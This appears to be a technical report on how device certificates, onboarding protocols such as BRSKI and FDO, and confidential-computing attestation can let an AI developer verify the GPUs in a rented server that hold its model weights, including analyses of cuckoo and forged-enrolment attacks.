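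A device can hold certificates from several authorities. SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a protocol that server components use to identify themselves and report measurements, gives a device up to eight numbered slots for certificate chains. The manufacturer's chain goes in slot 0, and an owner or a tenant can use another slot. Whoever requests a report chooses the slot. The cloud provider can request a chain that ends at the provider's root from a GPU, while the developer requests the manufacturer's chain from the same GPU.

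To fill a slot, the operator needs a certificate signing request from the device. The device returns one in response to the SPDM command GET_CSR but signs it only with the new key, so an attacker could substitute another key, as with an unprotected request in the factory. The draft proposes putting the request inside a second message, which the device signs with a key that is already certified, perhaps under slot 0. This outer message includes a nonce and lists what went into the new key, such as the owner's random value or the firmware, so the operator can tell whether the key depends on field entropy.

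Caliptra doesn't produce signing requests for its LDevID. The draft allows such devices to fill the inner signature with zeros and rely on the outer one.

An authority can also choose which of the device's keys to certify. For example, the developer can sign a certificate for the key that Caliptra derives from its first-stage firmware. If the operator changes that firmware, the key changes too and no longer matches the certificate. The developer can therefore check the firmware without comparing measurements each time, but must issue a new certificate after every legitimate update.

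The Open Compute Project calls this "deactivation" and warns that it is reversible. If the operator reinstalls the old firmware, the old key returns and the old certificate matches again. An operator could exploit this by restoring a version with a known flaw, if the chip still allowed that version to run. The developer would need to revoke the old certificate after each update to prevent this.

The draft's section on confidential computing is still blank, and the draft doesn't establish that any particular GPU accepts certificates from tenants. The developer would have to ask the cloud provider whether its GPUs do.

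### Between factory and field

Some devices leave the factory with a key but no certificate. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, distinguish three ways of supplying Caliptra chips:

- The manufacturer and owner are the same company, as when a cloud provider makes its own chips. The owner runs the whole process and can certify each factory key immediately or later. (Apple likewise certifies the server nodes in its own cloud.)
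- A manufacturer builds chips for one buyer. It installs the device secrets, collects the signing requests and sends them securely to the buyer. The chips arrive without a certificate, and the buyer signs one for each.
- A manufacturer sells to anyone. Its own authority certifies every chip, and the owner can add field entropy later.

Chips built for one buyer have a key from the factory and a certificate from the buyer. A break-in at the manufacturer's certificate authority no longer threatens the buyer, but a device secret copied at the factory is as dangerous as before. When a developer rents such a chip from a cloud provider, the certificate chain ends at the provider. The provider could certify a key of its own and pass it off as a chip's key, and the developer would have no manufacturer's certificate to check it against. The same is true when the provider makes the chips.

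AMD offers two keys for signing the attestation reports of confidential virtual machines, which the processor protects from their host. One, the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key), comes from secrets unique to one processor. IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each VCEK certificate covers one physical processor at one firmware level, so the key changes when AMD's firmware does. AMD distributes the certificates through an online service, and each certificate chain ends at AMD's root.

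The VLEK (Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key) belongs to a cloud provider instead of a chip. AMD's service keeps secret seeds for each enrolled provider and derives the keys from them, according to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*. The provider obtains a key from AMD and loads it into the processor with a firmware command. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes an intermediate authority just for these certificates, again under AMD's root. Roth explains in *crypto*, a change to the Linux kernel, that a virtual machine can request a signature from either the VLEK or the chip's own key.

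The VLEK is issued after delivery, but it isn't an owner's credential in the usual sense because AMD makes the key, certifies it and keeps the seed. A VLEK signature links the report to a provider enrolled with AMD. Someone who bought the same processor in a shop could not claim that link, so the signature helps the developer judge who controls the hardware. It doesn't identify the server, so a developer that has listed one processor should ask for the VCEK. Keeping the seeds at AMD also concentrates risk, because anyone who stole a provider's seed could presumably sign false reports in the name of that provider's whole fleet.

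Intel's platform registration combines factory and field in another way, with platform keys created in the operator's data centre but certified by Intel. When a server with several Intel processors first starts with this protection enabled, the processors agree on keys for the whole platform and produce a record called a platform manifest. The operator can't certify the keys itself, so it sends the manifest to Intel's registration service. Intel checks that the processors are genuine and can then certify the platform's key for attestation. If the operator later adds or replaces a processor, Intel has to be involved again.

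### When a device changes hands

A resold device should keep its factory identity and lose its seller's credentials. The buyer has to decide which certificate to start from. Housley (2021) writes in *Re*, a message to an IETF mailing list, that the choice depends on whether the buyer trusts the issuer of the seller's certificate (LDevID). If so, the buyer may be able to use that certificate to bring the device into its own system. If not, it makes more sense to reset the device and start from the factory key. Eliot Lear of Cisco, to whom Housley was replying, pointed out that the onboarding system FDO keeps a complete record of such transfers.

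The OPC Foundation notes that if a distributor signs a device's LDevID, anyone who accepts it is trusting the distributor to know where the device came from. A dishonest distributor could certify counterfeit devices.

Control of firmware also has to pass to the new owner. Some owners add their own signature to the manufacturer's firmware and configure the device to reject firmware without it. If they burn the matching public key into fuses, a later buyer can't replace it. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* warns that this effectively ties the hardware to its first owner, and that usable servers may end up in landfill.

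Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, wrote an Open Compute Project specification that makes the owner's firmware key replaceable. At first the device stores the key only until it loses power. To make it permanent, the owner adds a second "locking" key, and after that nobody can change the firmware key without a signature from the matching private key. Before a sale, the seller uses that private key to unlock the device, which then accepts the manufacturer's firmware keys again. The buyer can then install its own key without exchanging any keys with the seller.

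Under this scheme, whoever first installs a key on an unlocked device becomes its owner. Hillier and Zhang accept that an attacker might install a key before the buyer does, and they rely on attestation to expose the wrong key. They also let the manufacturer unlock a device that comes back for repair, in case the owner has lost the private key. A manufacturer may let owners disable this override, but an owner who does so and then loses the private key could have a useless device.

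For rented machines, the specification also considers giving the tenant the firmware key and the owner the locking key. A developer renting a server could then approve its firmware, while the cloud provider that owns it could still reclaim it. Hillier and Zhang describe this arrangement as still under discussion. The owner would still control what the device runs, and the tenant would rely heavily on attestation to check it.

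OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, links ownership more closely to identity. Its *Identities and Root Keys* describes an owner identity key specific to both the chip and its current owner, and according to *Device Attestation*, the owner's authority certifies that key. To sell the chip, the owner erases its secrets and signs an unlock request. According to *Ownership Transfer*, attestation reports then show an unlocked chip instead of naming an owner, and the chip derives different keys. The manufacturer takes no part and, according to OpenTitan, has no opportunity to interfere.

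### Factory keys and field credentials side by side

The table assumes that the device creates a new key for the field credential and that the owner's authority certifies it.

| | Factory identity key | Field credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The manufacturer, its certificate authority and anyone who handled the device secret | The owner's certificate authority, and the manufacturer during enrolment |
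| Who can revoke it | The manufacturer | The owner, by revoking the certificate or deleting it from a list |
| Renewal | Impossible in Caliptra; AMD's VCEK changes with firmware but still depends on the same chip secrets | At most twice through Caliptra's slots; as often as needed for TPM keys |
| Privacy | Every customer sees the same identity | The owner can leave out permanent identifiers, though Caliptra's own LDevID certificate includes them |
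| Resale | Still works for the buyer | The seller should revoke it, and the buyer issues another |
| Dependence on the manufacturer | Continues for as long as verifiers use the key | Greatest during enrolment; firmware updates and the chip's design still matter later |
| Behaviour offline | A stored root key is enough to check signatures, but revocation data goes stale | The same, except that the owner can keep a current list on its own network |

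Both credentials need some upkeep. The OPC Foundation notes that a device certificate with no practical expiry date may still depend on an authority's certificate that does expire, after which nobody can fully verify the device. It restricts long-lived certificates to authenticating devices when an owner first brings them into use. An owner's authority can issue shorter-lived certificates for daily use, but it must keep operating to renew them.

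### Five things that could go wrong

Suppose the cloud provider in the running example owns a server with Caliptra-style keys. The provider has programmed field entropy, enrolled the new LDevID key and signed a certificate for it.

A factory worker who copied the device secret before delivery can sign as the factory identity but can't compute C₁ without *E*, so the field credential remains secure. A certificate for the old factory key would not have helped, because the worker could still sign with that key. Some TPM attestation keys carry a similar risk. One TPM command creates the key from fresh random numbers, while another computes it from a stored seed, so a thief with a copy of the seed could recompute the key. The Trusted Computing Group's guidance permits either command.

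Anyone who copies both the device secret and *E* after field programming can repeat the entire calculation, which defeats both credentials. CHIPS Alliance gives the example of a chip returned for repair. This is a dangerous moment because, according to its provisioning guide, a chip in the repair state gives engineers debugging access that is unavailable in normal use. When the chip comes back, the owner could fill an unused slot and enrol it again, but would have to do this in person, since a thief with the copied secrets could imitate the chip's factory identity. Replacing the chip would be safer. Before discarding a chip, the owner can put it into a "scrap" state that erases the secrets in its fuses.

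In the third case, an attacker steals the signing key of the manufacturer's certificate authority and certifies false devices. The genuine server's factory key is still secret, but a verifier that checks only the manufacturer's chain can't tell the server from an impostor. The cloud provider's certificate can still be trusted, because the attacker can't sign as the provider's certificate authority. A verifier that had stored this server's factory public key would also be safe, since the false certificates would be for other keys. New devices are a problem for all of these verifiers, because the provider can no longer rely on the manufacturer's signature when it enrols them.

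When the cloud provider sells the server, the factory key still identifies it, so the buyer can check that the chips are genuine. The provider should revoke its own certificate at the time of sale. If it forgets and the buyer leaves the field entropy unchanged, the LDevID key still works, and the server can still authenticate as part of the provider's fleet. The same could happen after a theft. The seller can't impersonate the server later just by keeping a record of *E*, because C₁ also requires the device secret.

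The most important case for the developer is a hostile operator, and the provider's certificate gives no protection against one. The provider can create a key pair on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate describing that computer as a GPU server, and answer the developer's challenges itself. The factory key remains trustworthy as long as the provider can't extract it from the chip. A certificate that the developer issued for a key inside the server would also remain trustworthy if the provider couldn't extract that key and the developer had verified the factory identity first. The provider could still program another slot and change the LDevID key, but the developer's certificate would then stop matching.

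### Manufacturer, owner or both

The best argument for relying on the manufacturer is that it probably has less reason to cheat than the operator. The operator has the server, controls the network and might profit from copying the weights. The manufacturer is a separate company that sells to thousands of customers, and a proven forgery could cost it far more than one developer's weights are worth. Its root key also works from the first day, for servers from any cloud provider that uses the same chips. In the alleged Super Micro diversion, a certificate from the buyer's own authority would not have helped inspectors, since prosecutors say the buyer took part in the deception.

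The case for having the owner issue credentials is strongest when the owner also bears the risk, as when a developer buys servers and puts them in somebody else's building. The developer can check serial numbers against its purchase records and enrol every server by cable before shipping it. If a server goes missing, the developer can delete that server's key within minutes without asking the manufacturer. A theft at the developer's certificate authority would affect only its own fleet, whereas a theft at the manufacturer's could affect every customer. The developer also knows more about each server it installed than the manufacturer's staff ever will.

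A developer that rents its server is in a weaker position. It should require the manufacturer's certificate chain as proof of the hardware's identity and treat the provider's certificate as a statement about who controls the machine. If the GPUs accept a certificate from the developer, that certificate could tie later reports to the same chips, but only after the developer has checked the chips through the manufacturer.

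Designs rely on the factory key when issuing the field credential because a new public key doesn't show whether its private key is in a chip or on a laptop. Only a key that was already in the device, or a person standing next to it, can link the new key to the device. The factory key does this once, and the device then uses the field credential day to day.

Any mistake made at enrolment therefore carries over to the field credential. If a thief with a copied factory key answers in place of the server, the owner will sign a certificate for the thief's key. That certificate may remain in use after the theft is discovered. Suppose the owner enrols a server in March, and in June the manufacturer learns that someone copied the server's device secret and revokes the factory certificate. The owner's verifiers no longer check the manufacturer's revocation list, because the owner set up its own authority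 partly to avoid depending on the manufacturer. Unless someone compares the June revocations with the March enrolments, the verifiers will keep accepting the thief's key.

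## What can go wrong at initial pairing

Initial pairing is the first exchange in which a device and its owner accept each other's keys. The owner has to record a key that belongs to a chip in its server, and the server has to accept instructions only from its owner. Every later check relies on these keys, so an attacker who substitutes one during pairing may not need to break anything afterwards.

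*Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)* (Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, RFC 8995), an IETF standard for setting up new network equipment, separates four decisions. The owner has to establish which device has appeared and whether it wants that device. The device has to establish whose network it has reached and whether it should join. A factory identity key helps the owner with both decisions but doesn't help the device with its own, because the factory often doesn't know who will own a new server.

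### Accepting the first key that appears

The simplest method is trust on first use. Each side accepts the first key it receives, stores it, and treats any different key as a warning later. Suppose the cloud provider in the running example connects a new server to its management network and pairs with it this way:

1. The server sends its public key. The provider hasn't authenticated the server, since any machine on the network could have sent that key.
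2. The provider's enrolment system sends back its own public key. The server hasn't authenticated the provider either.
3. Both sides store what they received and use the stored keys to authenticate every later message.

An attacker who controls the network during the first two steps can replace each side's key with one of the attacker's own. The provider then stores an attacker's key as the server's, and the server stores an attacker's key as the provider's. This lets the attacker read and alter everything that passes between them. Later checks all succeed because they compare new messages with the wrong stored keys. No later step confirms the first exchange, so the authentication remains provisional.

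The method is popular because it needs no certificates and no help from the manufacturer. It also gives some protection, because an attacker who first interferes after pairing will trigger a warning. It works best where interference is unlikely during the few seconds that pairing takes. A developer who rents a server can't count on that, because the operator runs the network at all times, including during pairing.

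The device is also at risk, because a new server that accepts whoever connects first as its owner, known as trust on first use, may give a stranger full administrative control. Pritikin and colleagues compare such a device to a duckling, which for a short period after hatching will accept anything that looks like a mother duck as its mother. The ownership-transfer scheme by Hillier and Zhang carries the same risk. Pritikin and colleagues forbid trust on first use over the network for any device that follows their standard, but tolerate it on physical ports such as a console, where the attacker would have to be in the room.

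### A voucher from the manufacturer

BRSKI makes the manufacturer an intermediary. A new device has a factory identity key, and its firmware contains a public key for the manufacturer's voucher service. A voucher is a short signed statement that specifies which owner's certificate one device should accept. The owner runs a server called a registrar, which handles new devices.

1. The device looks for a nearby machine that can pass its messages to a registrar. Neither side has authenticated the other.
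2. The device and the registrar open an encrypted connection. The registrar sends its certificate, which the device can't check yet and accepts provisionally. The device sends its factory certificate and proves that it has the private key. If the registrar already trusts the manufacturer's root key, it has now authenticated the device.
3. The device signs a voucher request with its factory key. The request contains the device's serial number, a nonce and a copy of the registrar's certificate.
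4. The registrar checks that the copy matches its own certificate and decides whether it wants the device. It then sends a signed request of its own, normally with the device's request inside, to the voucher service. The registrar authenticates the service much as a browser authenticates a website. The service may or may not know who the registrar is.
5. The service logs the claim and signs a voucher containing the serial number, the nonce and a certificate for the owner.
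6. The registrar can inspect the voucher but can't change it. If satisfied, it passes the voucher on.
7. The device checks the manufacturer's signature, the serial number and the nonce. It then uses the certificate in the voucher to check the one the registrar sent at the beginning. If they agree, the device has authenticated the registrar and the connection is no longer provisional.
8. The device can now request a field credential over the same connection.

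Until the device has checked the voucher, its software has to treat everything it receives as potentially hostile. Encryption keeps third parties out of the connection, but the party at the other end may be the attacker.

The registrar can detect an attacker between it and the device by checking the certificate copied into the device's request. Without the registrar's private key, the attacker would have to show the device a certificate of their own. The device would copy that certificate into its request and sign it, and the registrar would close the connection because the certificate didn't match its own.

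An attacker could instead set up a registrar and try to claim the device. Whether this works depends on the manufacturer's voucher service. A strict service compares each claim with sales records, while a lax one issues a voucher to anyone who asks and only logs the claim. Pritikin and colleagues expect the lax policy to be common, because it spares manufacturers from tracking every device through the supply chain. A lax service amounts to trust on first use, so the real owner has to rely on the log. A buyer should be suspicious if a brand-new server's log already shows a claim by someone else, but by then the other party may have had complete control of the server. A buyer who never checks the log won't find out about the claim.

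Vouchers can also stay valid for too long. Pritikin and colleagues recommend a lifetime of about 20 minutes, which gives a device enough time to check one. Owners whose sites have no internet connection can obtain vouchers in advance, without a nonce, and many of these never expire. A seller who kept such a voucher could retake control of a server if it were reset to its factory settings and the seller could intercept its traffic. The log records these vouchers, so the buyer can at least see that one exists.

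If someone steals the manufacturer's voucher-signing key, servers already in use are fairly safe because they don't request vouchers until somebody resets them. Pritikin and colleagues describe an attacker reaching the reset button of a server in a locked cage by pushing a long paperclip through the ventilation holes, but they consider this rather unlikely. Theft of the key that signs factory certificates would be worse for buyers. The certificate normally contains the address of the voucher service, so the thief could build counterfeit servers that direct the registrar to the thief's own service, and every step of the protocol would appear to succeed.

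BRSKI gives the manufacturer some power over who can use its products, since the manufacturer can refuse a voucher for a server that the owner has reported stolen. The manufacturer also learns the internet address of any registrar that requests a voucher. But these requests happen only at pairing, and the registrar may be at a company's headquarters, far from the server.

### A voucher that travels with the device

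FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) settles ownership before anyone switches the device on. In FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0 20260402* (2026), the manufacturer gives each device a private key and the hash of a public key. That public key begins a chain of signatures in a separate digital file, the ownership voucher. (It has nothing to do with BRSKI's vouchers except the name.) Each seller extends the chain by signing the buyer's public key. If the manufacturer *m* sells a server to a distributor *d*, who sells it to the cloud provider *p*, the voucher contains, in simplified form:

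*pk*_m, Sign(*sk*_m, *pk*_d), Sign(*sk*_d, *pk*_p)

The server has stored H(*pk*_m), so it can check that the first key matches this hash and then follow the signatures to *pk*_p, its current owner's key. Similarly, in the *detailed protocol description* of Secure Device Onboard, an older protocol of the same kind, the hash in the device must match the first entry of the voucher.

Pairing begins when someone installs the server and turns it on. The server doesn't yet have its owner's network address, so it requests the address from a rendezvous server, which stores such addresses.

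| Stage | What happens | Who has authenticated whom | What is still provisional |
|---|---|---|---|
| TO0 | The provider registers its address with the rendezvous server | The rendezvous server has authenticated the provider, which signs with the last key in the voucher | The provider and the device have not yet met |
| TO1 | The device asks the rendezvous server for the address | The rendezvous server has authenticated the device, which signs with its device key | The device can't yet tell whether the address leads to its owner |
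| TO2, until a message called SetupDevice20 | The provider and the device exchange proofs and agree on encryption keys | Each is authenticating the other | The whole connection, until both proofs pass |
| TO2, afterwards | The provider sends new credentials and settings | Both have authenticated each other | Nothing |

A false address from the rendezvous server would waste time but shouldn't give an attacker control, because TO2 includes all the security checks and doesn't depend on the earlier stages.

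In FDO's usual mode, the owner does not need to trust the person who installs the server, because the device takes no instructions from the installer, who may not even know that the protocol is running. This suits a data centre in another country, where the installer may work for a contractor. The FIDO Alliance also describes a simpler mode in which the device accepts guidance from the installer, so the owner has to trust that person.

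With FDO, the manufacturer doesn't have to approve the owner at the time of pairing, but the owner depends on everyone who previously held the server. A thief with the distributor's private key could sign the server over to themselves. A dishonest distributor could sign the same server over to two buyers. Each buyer would have a valid chain of signatures, and neither could tell from the chain that the other existed. The device would presumably accept whichever buyer reached it first. A central log like BRSKI's would reveal the second claim, but it would involve the manufacturer again.

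### Whether AI servers use these protocols

Pritikin and colleagues wrote BRSKI for internet providers and large companies that want to set up network equipment automatically. It covers devices from home routers to large routers in guarded data centres, and the latter are fairly similar to GPU servers. Still, anyone who uses BRSKI for another purpose is supposed to publish a separate analysis of its security and privacy for that use.

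FDO was first meant for small connected devices (the internet of things). The FIDO Alliance now intends it for any device that has to join a computing platform, and allows the device to protect its keys with a TPM. Either protocol could probably be adapted to a GPU server, but its scope isn't evidence that cloud providers have done so.

CHIPS Alliance's published design for Caliptra chips doesn't prescribe BRSKI or FDO for registering a server's LDevID. Owners who want to certify the LDevID with their own authority must use what CHIPS Alliance calls "proprietary flows". A large cloud provider may well have its own enrolment system, which outsiders can't inspect, so the developer should ask which protocol the provider used and what it checked besides the factory key.

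Even if the provider used BRSKI or FDO, two gaps would remain for the developer. First, each of the eight GPUs has its own key, so enrolling the server under a single identity doesn't enrol them. FDO might help here, as an owner can run it several times in a row to set up different parts of a device. Second, both protocols pair a server with its owner, but the developer is only a tenant. The developer's first contact with the server is in effect another initial pairing, because the developer has to decide whether to accept the server's keys over a network that the provider controls.

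### The cuckoo attack

Even a valid certificate chain shows only that a genuine chip produced an answer, and that chip could be in a different machine from the one being checked. Parno described this problem for TPMs in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) and called it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

In his example, Alice wants to know whether her computer is safe to use. She has a small trusted device that can send the computer a challenge, and she is sure nobody has tampered with the computer's hardware. But the computer is infected with malware, which forwards the challenge to a second computer in the attacker's possession. The second computer runs approved software, and its TPM signs a truthful report of this. The malware passes the report to Alice, who concludes her own computer is clean and types in her passwords.

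Parno uses predicate logic to find the mistaken assumption. Let *C* be Alice's computer, *M* the attacker's machine and *T* the TPM inside *M*. With shorter names for his predicates, the facts are:

Secure(*C*), ¬Secure(*M*), In(*T*, *M*), Claims(*C*, *T*)

"Secure" refers to physical security, and the last fact means that software on Alice's computer claims *T* as its own TPM. Alice reasons with three rules, which apply to any computer *c* and any TPM *t*:

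Claims(*c*, *t*) → In(*t*, *c*)

In(*t*, *c*) ∧ Secure(*c*) → Trusted(*t*)

In(*t*, *c*) ∧ ¬Secure(*c*) → ¬Trusted(*t*)

Her computer claims *T*, so she infers that *T* is inside it. Since her computer is physically secure, she concludes that *T* is trustworthy. But *T* is really inside *M*, which isn't secure, so the rules also imply that *T* is untrustworthy. The contradiction comes from letting a computer's own claim settle which TPM it contains. Parno would replace that rule with one that requires either a secure hardware connection to the TPM or the word of a trusted person *p*:

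TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ Vouches(*p*, *t*, *c*) → In(*t*, *c*)

A nonce shows that a signature is new, but not which machine produced it. Suppose the developer in the running example sends a nonce to the rented server, and the provider forwards it to another genuine server in a different building. That server signs the nonce, its measurements and its public key *K*. The developer then receives a fresh signature, approved measurements and a valid certificate chain from the wrong server.

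Including *K* in the report ensures that only the server that signed it can decrypt the weights, so the provider can't send them to a third machine, but the server that signed is still the wrong one. In Parno's example, secrets encrypted for the attacker's TPM are exposed, because TPM makers don't promise protection against someone who physically has the chip. The developer's loss depends on how well the other server's processors and GPUs resist physical attack. If they resist it, the weights remain in a protected environment, although perhaps in the wrong country or under the wrong party's control. If they don't, a provider could keep one compromised server and use it to respond in place of all the others.

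### Testing Parno's remedies

Parno shows that cutting the network connection to keep malware from reaching the second machine doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who has the other TPM could extract its private key and give the key to the malware in advance. The malware could then imitate the TPM without any connection.

Timing the answer doesn't work well either. TPMs at the time needed half a second or more to sign. Light can travel nearly four times around the Earth in half a second, so a time limit long enough for the nearest TPM to answer would also let one on another continent pass.

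Alice also can't remove the malware first, because she needs the TPM's report to find out whether there is any. Parno considers a test that detects malware by the slowdown it causes in certain calculations. To use this test, Alice would have to reliably cut the network connection and know exactly which hardware she had, which is too much to expect of most users.

The remaining proposals try to create a reliable link between a person and the chip. The last column applies them to the rented server.

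| Remedy | Advantage | Weakness for Alice | Weakness for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A special port wired to the TPM | Leaves little room for user error | Manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector | Someone the developer trusts must be on site |
| An existing port such as USB | Needs no new hardware | Malware can redirect the connection | The operator can redirect it too |
| A special button that starts a secure connection | Malware can't override it | She may plug in her checking device too early | Someone the developer trusts must press it |
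| The key's hash in a barcode on the case | Easy to photograph | Someone may cover or replace it | The operator can move it to another case |
| The key's hash as printed text | Needs no camera | She must copy a long string correctly | The same, unless the manufacturer sends the text directly |
| The start-up firmware displays the key | Needs no extra device | She can't tell whether that firmware is trustworthy | The operator controls the screen |
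| A third party certifies which machine holds the TPM | Easy to check by computer | The third party has to solve the same problem | The developer can't see which machine the certificate means |

Parno considers the special port the most secure remedy and the printed text the most practical, but finds none of the remedies fully satisfactory. They all assume that Alice, or someone she trusts, can vouch for the computer's physical security. He notes that this may not be true of public kiosks, and a rented server is more like a kiosk than like Alice's own computer. A special port would help the developer only if the person connecting the cable worked for the developer rather than the operator.

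The alleged Super Micro diversion shows how a barcode could fail. Anyone who could move serial-number stickers onto replicas could also have moved a barcode of the server's key. If a replica then forwarded an inspector's challenge to the real server in China, the answer would have matched the barcode.

### A forged LDevID during enrolment

An owner who checks a server's factory key against a list of expected keys can detect a cuckoo attack, because the other machine's key isn't on the list. This check can't detect a thief who has copied the right server's device secret, so CHIPS Alliance warns owners not to rely on the factory key alone when they register an LDevID.

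Suppose a factory worker copied the secret before delivery, and an accomplice has broken into the cloud provider's management network. The provider enrols the server remotely:

1. The provider programs random bytes as field entropy, and the chip issues a certificate for its new LDevID key.
2. The accomplice intercepts the certificate. On a laptop, they create a different key pair and use the copied factory key to sign a certificate that looks the same except for the new public key.
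3. The provider receives the forged certificate and follows the chain to the server's factory key and the manufacturer's root. The factory key is on the provider's list of purchased servers, so everything seems correct.
4. The provider sends a nonce, and the laptop signs it with the forged LDevID key.
5. The provider records the forged key as the server's credential and signs a certificate for it.

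The laptop can now issue certificates for firmware that it isn't running and send reports with any measurements the accomplice chooses. Other parties that trust the provider's certificate authority would accept the laptop as a GPU server. If the developer were one of them, it might encrypt the key to its model weights for the laptop, which has no GPUs.

The attack in this example worked because the provider recorded the wrong key. Field entropy still kept the random bytes and the real LDevID's private key secret from the accomplice, who didn't need them. BRSKI wouldn't have prevented this, since it authenticates the device with the factory key, and its voucher only protects the device from a false owner. FDO would be just as vulnerable if the thief could compute the device key it uses.

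The accomplice has to keep intercepting the genuine server's traffic or risk discovery. The server's reports lead back to its real LDevID, which doesn't match the provider's records, so the first report that gets through will fail verification. An administrator may mistake this failure for a technical fault and enrol the server again, which gives the accomplice another opportunity. It would be safer to treat a failure soon after enrolment as a possible attack and repeat the enrolment in person.

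### Pairing flaws in Unitree robots

The Chinese company Unitree sells four-legged and humanoid robots whose owners set up Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that an attacker within Bluetooth range could use this set-up channel to take full control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The flaw affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw's presence across these models to their shared firmware.

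The robots encrypted the set-up messages, but Unitree had written the encryption keys into the firmware, and Makris had published them in July. Anyone with those keys could pass as an authorised user. The robots also did not check the network settings they received, so an attacker could run commands with full privileges.

This was weaker than trust on first use, because setting up a robot did not protect its owner from the next person with the keys. A compromised robot could also infect others within range without anyone's help, which could put a whole fleet at risk. Makris was concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, in the United Kingdom, had begun testing a Go2. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and say that it stopped replying in July. On 29 September the company announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

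Similar problems continued into 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found two more ways to take over the G1 EDU. One starts over Bluetooth and involves a message that the robot accepts without pairing. Unitree had also failed to check properly whether a cloud account belonged to a particular robot's owner, which could expose other people's robots. It corrected that check in July 2026, but in late August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware release fixed the two new flaws.

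These cases show that encryption does little to secure pairing when every device depends on keys that an outsider can obtain. A unique factory key in each robot would have stopped one robot's key from opening the others, but the robot would still have needed a way to recognise its owner. Robots differ from data-centre servers, and we can't infer from these cases how often cloud providers make similar mistakes.

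### Which remedies help

The most reliable defence is for a trusted person to read the new key directly from the chip. BRSKI allows a technician to start enrolment from a console and compare a short fingerprint on the screen with the registrar's. Pritikin and colleagues present automatic pairing partly as a way to avoid flying senior experts to distant sites, which suggests how expensive manual pairing can be. The console cable must also connect to the right component. If it connects to ordinary software on the server, that software could display an attacker's key, just as malware could redirect Alice's USB connection.

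A BRSKI registrar can accept every device from a manufacturer, every device of a certain type, or only individual devices on a list. The first two options leave room for a cuckoo attack. The registrar should take the serial number from the factory certificate, because the device could put any number in its own request. A list of public keys is better than a list of serial numbers because it remains useful if someone steals the manufacturer's certificate-signing key. The developer also needs to get the list from someone other than the provider, because the provider could list the keys of any machines it wanted to use.

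Inspection alone mainly confirms that a machine is present and has no obvious signs of having been opened. An inspector can't see which private key is inside. Unplugging the server to see whether its answers stop wouldn't prove that it holds the right key, since a replica that was forwarding messages would also stop answering.

A short pairing window gives an outsider less time to interfere and would probably have limited the spread of an attack between Unitree robots. But it doesn't hinder an operator who controls the network throughout, or an accomplice with a laptop ready to answer.

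| Remedy | Attacker substitutes a key made on a laptop | Genuine chip in another machine answers | Thief has copied the device secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Manufacturer's certificate chain | Stops it | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Separate list of factory keys | Stops it | Stops it | Doesn't help |
| Trusted person reads the LDevID key from the chip | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
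| Inspection without a connection to the chip | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Short pairing window | Helps against outsiders | Helps against outsiders | Helps against outsiders |

(The table assumes that the manufacturer's certificate authority is sound and that nobody can extract a key from a chip after delivery.)

For the rented server, the developer should ask the manufacturer for the eight GPUs' public keys and accept no others. If the manufacturer agrees, a different GPU can't answer in their place. The provider could still put those eight GPUs somewhere else, and someone who had copied their device secrets at the factory could still imitate them. A developer signing a long lease on dedicated servers could send an engineer to enrol them in person. A developer renting by the week probably won't, and has to rely on the manufacturer having kept the device secrets safe.

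## Checking an accelerator inside a rented server

A developer with a list of eight public keys can recognise the GPUs it is paying for, but it still has to find out what they are running and whether the operator can read the data going in and out. With Nvidia's chips, this means checking the server's main processor too, because GPU confidential computing extends the protected environment of a confidential virtual machine and can't operate alone, as Gu and colleagues explain.

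Two independent studies tested this on H100 servers. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD processors and eight H100s, much like the one in the running example. Their system didn't yet support several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine, so they attached only one GPU. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes tests by CENSUS, a Greek security company, on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors.

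### Starting the virtual machine

The provider's host software starts the virtual machine, and the processor encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host can't read. Intel calls this protection TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), and AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. The processor also records measurements for a signed report, which Intel calls a quote. CENSUS considers these fields of a TDX quote critical:

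- MRSEAM measures the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the host.
- MRTD measures the first firmware inside the virtual machine.
- RTMR0 to RTMR3 are registers that record later stages of start-up.
- REPORTDATA holds 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses, typically a nonce or a hash.

The virtual machine can't sign a quote itself, so it passes a local report to a small Intel program that runs outside it and signs the quote. A valid quote with the expected measurements shows that a genuine Intel processor started approved software in a protected virtual machine, but it contains no information about a GPU.

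Some of the reference values are hard to check. CENSUS built its own Ubuntu image and predicted RTMR1 exactly. It could also reproduce MRTD with a Google tool, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code, so a match shows only that the firmware is Google's. Intel had no process for outsiders to rebuild the TDX module and compare the result with MRSEAM.

The developer should also check what signs the report. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a hardware module signs some reports and a software TPM signs others. The provider presumably controls the software TPM, so its signature is weaker evidence if the provider is hostile.

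### Booting the GPU and opening a session

The GPU has several small processors that start in sequence. On boards with an external security chip, that chip and the GPU's own read-only code both check the first firmware. Nvidia must also have signed every later stage. The driver inside the virtual machine supplies some of this firmware through memory that the host can reach, and the GPU verifies the signature before running it. These checks keep out firmware that Nvidia didn't sign, but the developer can't learn from them which signed version is running.

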